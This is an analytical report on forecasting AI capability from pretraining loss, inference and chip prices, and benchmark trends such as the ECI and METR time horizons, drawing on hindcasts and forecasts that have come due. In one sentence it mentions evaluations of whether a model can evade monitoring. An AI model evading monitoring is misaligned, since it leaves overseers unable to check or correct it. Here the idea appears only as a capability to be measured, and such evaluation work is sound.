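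How long the new rate will last is unclear. It cannot continue for five years, because the loss would then reach zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. The newer line also covers less than a year. Another possible explanation for the break, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fast decline is catching up and should fade. gw does not claim to have established this but considers it the leading explanation.

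The earlier, slow period may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of dividing text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. If the same text took 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 per new token would equal about 0.86 per old token. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set of code is small.

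### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and argued against relying on loss alone. He and McCandlish led the 2020 OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous, so neither is likely to underrate them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

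His main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
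| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed while the capability score rose 22 points. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's, that gain equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Low loss can therefore serve as an early warning of high capability, but high loss is little evidence that a model's capability is low.

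Kaplan also objects that developers could change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it, without changing what it can do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite if the test contained a Z. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

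A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan considers this potentially less safe, and it would further weaken the link between loss and capability. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Kaplan also points out that labs could spend the pause finding better training methods.

Pachocki had anticipated several of these problems. He acknowledges in his essay that loss misses advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare between developers, does not correspond to particular dangerous abilities and has an unknown floor. He also asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two sides disagree less than the contrast between loss and capability tests suggests. Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and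 a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still think a limit on loss would be better than none, because it would slow at least one source of progress. They consider comparing developers the easier problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, but an outside body could build one dataset and test every developer's models on it.

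## Do falling AI prices forecast capability?

Falling prices are a reasonable guide to how soon an existing AI ability will become widely affordable, but a poor guide to what AI will be able to do next. The historical hindcasts support price more directly than any other AI metric, but "the price of AI" can mean several things.

### Five kinds of price

| Quantity | What it measures | What can change it besides better AI |
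|---|---|---|
| Price per token | The charge for a fixed amount of text that a model reads or writes | Discounts and competition |
| Price of a fixed score | The least anyone must pay to reach a given benchmark score | Training aimed at the benchmark |
| Cost of a task | The total charge for one completed job | How long the model works on it |
| Training cost to a fixed performance | The cost of building a model as good as an earlier one | Cheaper chips |
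| Chip rental price | The charge for one chip for one hour | Shortages and gluts |

The cost of a task is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token. The price per token has to cover the chip's hourly rent divided by the tokens it produces in an hour, plus other costs and profit. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces a million tokens an hour. If better software triples its output while the rent rises 40%, the chip cost of a million tokens falls from $2 to $0.93. Rents and token prices can therefore move in opposite directions.

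### The price of a fixed score

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) tracks the price of the cheapest model that could match an earlier model's score. It includes each model that reached the score at a lower price per token than any before it, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

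Matching GPT-4's 33% score on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. A line fitted to six prices gives a fall of 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone give 27-fold.

The fastest decline, about 900-fold a year, was in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same exam. That rate is based on only four prices over seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

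Tabarrok's later figures for GPQA Diamond allow a rough out-of-sample check. If the price of a 75% score had fallen 50-fold a year from $0.30 a question in January 2025, it would have reached about $0.0008 by mid-2026. It actually reached $0.0004. The forecast was good, within a factor of two, but this is a single, striking example. The full range of declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, would have given forecasts from about a cent to a thousandth of a cent.

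### How much of the fall comes from algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted

log(benchmark cost) = constant + b × performance + c × time

where performance is the score converted to log-odds and c gives the yearly price change at a given score. Their main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

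| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The programming estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that costs rose. The rate of decline also depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

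To estimate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year for these models. Dividing by a 1.43-fold yearly improvement in hardware leaves 3.2-fold for algorithms. The remaining difference between open-weight models and all models is a factor of 1.15, which they attribute to shrinking profit margins. The three factors multiply to 5.3:

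1.15 × 1.43 × 3.2 ≈ 5.3

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond and just under half on the mathematics test. "Algorithms" here covers everything that hardware and margins don't explain, including better training data and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). The estimate also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that earlier ones had beaten, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the uncertainty interval includes a rise.

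### A token is not a fixed unit

Like the transistor, the token has changed. A model in 2023 usually answered straight away, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study because comparing them with other models on price per token would have been misleading.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 used only 5 million to reach the same score, at about a third of the total cost. Each token therefore cost nearly three times as much, so a series of token prices would have risen steeply while the same result became cheaper.

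A threefold price fall in eight months is about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and no longer considers its 2025 study ideal evidence. That study omitted reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to developers training for the benchmarks.

Bills can also rise while prices fall. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the better score costs ten times what the old one did. Gundlach and colleagues found that some benchmark progress came from this kind of extra spending. The best scores rose faster than scores at constant cost, by 48% on GPQA Diamond, 14% for mathematics and 12% for programming.

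### What the typical buyer pays

The lowest price for a fixed score reflects only the best available deal in the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds price indices from 21,024 posted prices. The simplest index, which follows each model's price from month to month, fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of constant quality, fell 40% a year. The two differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

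Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, because important new models went on sale in those months. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. At its average rate it would have dropped by about 0.3 in log terms, which is just outside Zhu's 95% interval for the actual change.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a faster quality-adjusted price decline of 71% a year, using data from February 2024 to October 2026 weighted towards heavily used models. The average price paid fell only 17% a year. Prices also seem to be falling faster for cheaper models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

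| Source | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | Up to early 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost of a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score, most efficient models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token at constant quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold |
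| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

These rates are compatible because they cover different periods and are useful for different forecasts. The lowest price matters for predicting when a task will first be possible for a dollar. A typical company's future AI bill depends on average prices and how many tokens the company will use.

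The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, though. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but under two of the three statistical methods the yearly decline shrank by 0.4 to 0.5 in log terms, nearly as much as the main estimate of 0.51. Zhu also could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted cost of a completed task. This is weak evidence against Roodman's thirteenfold fall, because Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data.

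### The cost of training to a fixed performance

Researchers were measuring the compute needed to match an older model long before companies published chatbot prices. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, training a model to match it took 44 times less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates this improvement in algorithms from the falling price of compute, which also makes training cheaper.

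*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects later estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8.4 months for language models and every 9 months for image classifiers. These are reductions of 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year, close to the 3.2-fold annual fall in the price of using models that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms.

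A very different estimate comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular improvements. They could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. A developer training small models would therefore have seen much less progress, and an efficiency trend measured at one scale may not hold at another.

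The price of using a model can fall faster than algorithms improve because developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each use tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Part of the fall in prices therefore comes from growth in training compute, so the two metrics are not independent evidence of progress.

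Of the five prices, training efficiency is the most closely linked to future capability. A developer who can match last year's model with a third of the compute can also use the full amount to train a better one. But forecasting how much better that model will be also requires a forecast of training compute.

### Does Wright's law apply to AI?

Wright's law needs a count of cumulative production, and AI has no obvious unit to count. Candidates include chips sold, tokens generated and models trained. Nobody seems to have published a fit of Wright's law to AI prices.

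A Wright's law fitted to AI prices would be hard to interpret because, as Sahal pointed out, any two steady exponentials will produce one. With prices falling thirteenfold a year, a forecaster who counts computing capacity, which Emberson estimates has grown 3.3-fold a year, gets an exponent of log 13 ÷ log 3.3, or about 2.1. Each doubling of capacity then cuts the price by 77%. If the forecaster counts tokens instead, and cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year, the exponent is 1.1 and each doubling cuts the price by 54%. Both versions fit the same prices equally well.

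Chips offer a slightly better test because their production has not grown steadily. Over the whole period, performance per dollar rose 49% a year while capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, which gives an exponent of 0.33, close to the 0.38 for solar panels. But performance per dollar did not rise fastest when production grew fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year after that. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

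Wright's law predicts that improvement would have been fastest in 2023, and Moore's law predicts a steady rate, so neither matches what happened. But chips improve in generations, so a record this short mainly reflects when one product launched.

### When chips became more expensive

Chip rents show that a falling price can suddenly start rising. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the price of compute had been falling about 30% a year before it rose 30% in four months in early 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year contract for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Extending the old trend from October would have given a March forecast of about $1.47, which is too low by a factor of 1.6. That five-month error is as large as the typical five-year error for solar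 panels.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and generated media, and to a shortage of memory. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Manufacturers raised server prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled projects, which made the chip shortage worse. The market research firm TrendForce expects server memory prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power.

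Rents have stayed volatile. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100 reached $3.28 an hour in September, up 22% in a month. The level also depends on whether an index measures transactions or advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions and $3.53 for advertised prices in the same month. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise probably reflects better chips joining the newest group.

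Expensive chips don't necessarily make AI work more expensive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do nearly 80% more of this work, enough to offset a large increase in chip rents. The opposing effects of higher rents and more work per unit of compute may help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026.

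Higher rents for AI chips can be a sign of progress. Todd argues that the price of compute should move towards the value of the work it can do. An H100 rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI could fully replace a remote worker who earns $50 an hour, companies would pay far more than $2 an hour for the chip. A forecaster who treats falling rents as a sign of progress would then mistake the rise for a lack of progress.

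The most capable models may also become more expensive while older abilities get cheaper. Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a hint that the model was about five times larger. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of frontier access for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models.

### What a price trend can forecast

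A given score has no market price until some model reaches it. The price trend starts only then, so it can't predict when a new ability will arrive. For example, the falling price of matching GPT-4's science score could not have shown when a model would first score 90%.

Price is more useful once an ability exists but costs too much for most people. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task running o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in late 2024. If the price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the same performance would cost $30 to $120 a task after two years. Similarly, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were no more than a year behind the frontier.

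However, the cheaper model may not fully replace the original. Epoch AI warns that distilled models seem to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of reliable work. Models may also need a minimum size to have strong general abilities, which would eventually slow the decline in prices.

Even extremely cheap AI has limited value if it can't do the whole job. Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result. If AI can do a share α of them, then however cheap it becomes, research output can't exceed

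human-only output × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited free AI that could do half the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold. If no task could make up for another, σ would be zero and the limit would be twofold. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the sixfold figure is only illustrative. Raising the limit requires AI that can do more of the tasks, which a price series for existing abilities doesn't measure. Tadepalli estimates that part of progress from METR's time horizons instead.

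## How well do benchmark trends forecast later benchmark results?

Forecasts from benchmark trends have mostly been too low since 2024, because scores began rising faster. A line fitted to ECI scores from before April 2024 would have been about 14 points too low two years later, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Lines fitted since then have come closer but have still been too low. The hardest tasks also no longer measure the best models well.

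### Why a single test is a poor guide

A benchmark's floor is the score of a random guesser, which is 25% on a test with four options per question, and its ceiling can be below 100% if the answer key contains errors. Two models that are both at the floor or both at the ceiling get the same score even if one is much better. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 and its predecessor, which would both score zero on FrontierMath although GPT-2 was much more capable. Near the ceiling, o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

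Benchmark scores can rise from near the minimum to near the maximum within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that top models had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but six months later won more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. A trend fitted to earlier results would have been nearly flat, while one fitted to results from those six months would soon have predicted win rates above 100%.

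Scores can also rise without any general gain in ability. Test questions sometimes end up in training data, a problem called contamination, and developers can train a model for one test's format. Neither kind of gain carries over to a new test. Other faults are also common in benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, called three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

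The two main ways around these limits are to combine many tests of different difficulty, as the ECI does, and to use a unit with no maximum, as METR's time horizon does.

### How the ECI joins tests together

The ECI rests on a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

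For a model's score on a benchmark with slope α to rise from 10% to 90%, its capability must increase by 4.4 ÷ α units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, so this rise would take two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4.

Two models can be compared without a common test if other models link their tests. Here is a simple example:

1. Set the difficulty of an old test at 0 and its slope at 1. Model A scores 50% on it, so A's capability is 0.
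2. Model B scores 82% on the old test, so B's capability is 1.5.
3. Model B also takes a newer test and scores 38%, which puts B half a unit below that test's difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 2.
4. Model C takes only the newer test and scores 82%, so C is 1.5 units above its difficulty, at 3.5.

This assumes that the newer test also has a slope of 1. If its slope is 2, the same scores imply a difficulty of 1.75 for the test and a capability of only 2.5 for model C. Estimating the slope requires at least two models whose capabilities are already known from other tests. A wrong slope stretches or shrinks every capability gap measured on the newer test.

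In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and used WinoGrande as the equivalent of the old test in the example. Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to a Bayesian model, which Barry says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

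A single capability number predicts most scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest tests, where most models are still on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues therefore think their method probably overstates those tests' difficulty.

The choice of tests also affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding information.

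### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who checked the task for errors.

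A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's formula with human time in place of estimated difficulty.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. With natural logarithms, it is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate.

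A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be far from 50%. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

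The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times. However, a consistent error in those times as large as the normal difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. That would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months if horizons double every four months, or by more than eight if they double every seven. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, and if they had, the doubling time could change too.

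The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

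### Epoch AI's hindcast

The most thorough test of benchmark trends is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It compared eight curves to find which best predicted later results on four measures.

| Measure | Earliest cut-off date | Best-performing curve |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | January 2024 | Separate lines |
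| An index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| An index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | One straight line |

The simplest candidate was one straight line. A second used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed a single bend in the line where the data supported it. The other five were smooth curves that could speed up by different amounts. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

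Epoch AI moved the cut-off forward one observation at a time. At each step it calculated the RMSE for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before comparing the curves, it chose six months as the main test because the data covered too short a period to judge much longer forecasts.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI got broadly the same result with four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevented frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

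Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't establish how fast progress will be in a few years. Curves that nearly agree over six months can differ greatly later. If one curve rises by a steady 14 points a year and another starts at that rate but speeds up by 3 points a year each year, they differ by less than half a point after six months and by 24 points after four years.

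The winning curve also relied on hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, that September. The hindcast therefore shows that separate lines became a good rule once there were reasoning models to fit, but not that anyone could have used the rule to predict their arrival.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. The result is uncertain because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found that a single curve fitted progress on the test from June 2023 to February 2026, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take humans.

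The measures on which progress sped up focus on mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

### How far a forecast from early 2024 would have missed

In a separate analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025.

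| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.9 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The two rates differ by 7.1 points a year, so a forecast that was accurate in April 2024 and used the old rate would have been about 14 points too low by April 2026. At the old rate, the index would have reached its actual April 2026 level 1.7 years later.

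The result is similar for individual models. GPT-4o scored 128.3 on its release in May 2024. Adding 8.3 points a year to that score gives a forecast of 141 for 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro was released and scored 154. The forecast would have been 13 points too low after a year and a half.

A forecast made from a later date would have been more accurate. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their version of the index from the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the following year's results. They chose that date because it was one of the hardest to forecast from, just before reasoning models arrived. But the forecast covered only one year, and the fitted data already included a few months of faster growth.

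Changes in the trend are hard to recognise soon after they happen. Ho and colleagues tested a detector on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. On the real data, it measured a 1.95-fold increase in the rate of progress in 2024, just below the twofold threshold for an alarm.

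### Did newer tests cause the acceleration?

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from a change in the tests, as Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argued in August 2026. He pointed out that many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and that most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Adding them shifted the ECI's measure of general capability towards what reasoning models do best.

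Newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Lewis found that those released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, so the same gain in ability produces a larger rise in score.

METR's time horizon could have a similar problem. Its shortest tasks are single actions, while the longer ones require a series of steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 36% to 67%. A model that improves steadily could therefore seem to improve faster when it moves from the short tasks to the long ones. If so, the 2024 speedup in both the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it appears.

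The ECI's formula corrects for steeper tests by giving each benchmark its own slope. In the example with models A, B and C, accounting for the newer test's slope of 2 reduced the gap between A and C. But the correction works only if the estimated slopes are right and every benchmark follows the same S-shape. Lewis doubts that they all share that shape, and the fitting method lowers the slope estimates. When he removed that effect, the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the older ones, instead of 1.5 times.

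If the twofold figure is right, the index exaggerates gains on newer tests by about a third relative to gains on older ones. Correcting for this lowers the measured acceleration from 1.85-fold to about 1.4-fold. This rough calculation doesn't account for the shift towards mathematics and programming, which is harder to measure.

Epoch AI's other measures don't settle the matter. The mathematics index uses individual questions, each with its own slope, and still shows acceleration. However, it covers one of the skills that Lewis thinks the new tests favour, and most of its benchmarks are recent. Lewis would expect no acceleration on WeirdML, because it is a single test with a relatively shallow slope. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers hadn't trained for WeirdML's restrictions, also predicts no acceleration.

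Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard, which could also have made time horizons rise too easily in 2024. The horizon was about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February that year and 30 minutes for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet by October. But growth stayed fast beyond that range. METR's original estimates rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling every 4.2 months. The similar difficulty of the shorter tasks can't explain that pace, although Lewis's point about multi-step tasks still could.

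The evidence supports a real acceleration in mathematics and programming, but its size is uncertain. The 14-point miss is the same whatever caused it, so the cause matters less to someone forecasting the ECI itself than to someone using the index to predict what AI can do outside the tests.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts were published before the results were known, which makes them a fairer test than a hindcast. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on their original scale, and the ECI sets those models at 130 and 150. Their trend line therefore rises about 13 ECI points a year and reaches 167 in November 2026.

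The actual record that month was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The forecast was too low by about 7 points, or half a year of progress. Even a growth rate of 0.67 units a year, the top of the 95% interval, gives only about 170. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed the tests and the method, but Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 also scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

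Much of that rise was recent. In late October, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were tied at 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon also looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, the longest horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

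Cotra's forecast of growth from 5 hours to 24 implied, at a steady rate, a horizon of just under 7 hours by early February. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, 1.8 times as long. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the measurement's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the roughly 7 hours she had implied, so the measurement alone could not show that her forecast was wrong.

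### When the tasks are too short

METR's estimates become less certain as models begin to succeed on its longest tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Locating that point requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, and when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the test has few tasks beyond its horizon.

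The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimated ones. In February, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so a forecast could have been wrong by most of a year and still fallen within it.

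Near the limit, even failures on easy tasks can affect the estimate in unexpected ways. According to Lewis, if Opus 4.6's results were changed so that it succeeded on every short task it had failed, its horizon would fall by about 25%. The extra successes would make the fitted curve steeper, so it would cross 50% at a shorter task length.

METR released new measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement.

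METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that requires judgement, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in programming tasks would not have predicted these results, although the record is still too short to tell whether judgement is improving more slowly or just started from a lower level.

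### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's own version of the ECI can include models the company has not released. Its scores for older models were similar to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI scored o1 at 142.3 and o3 at 146.8, while Anthropic scored them at 142.5 and 149. Both scored GPT-4.5 at about 137.

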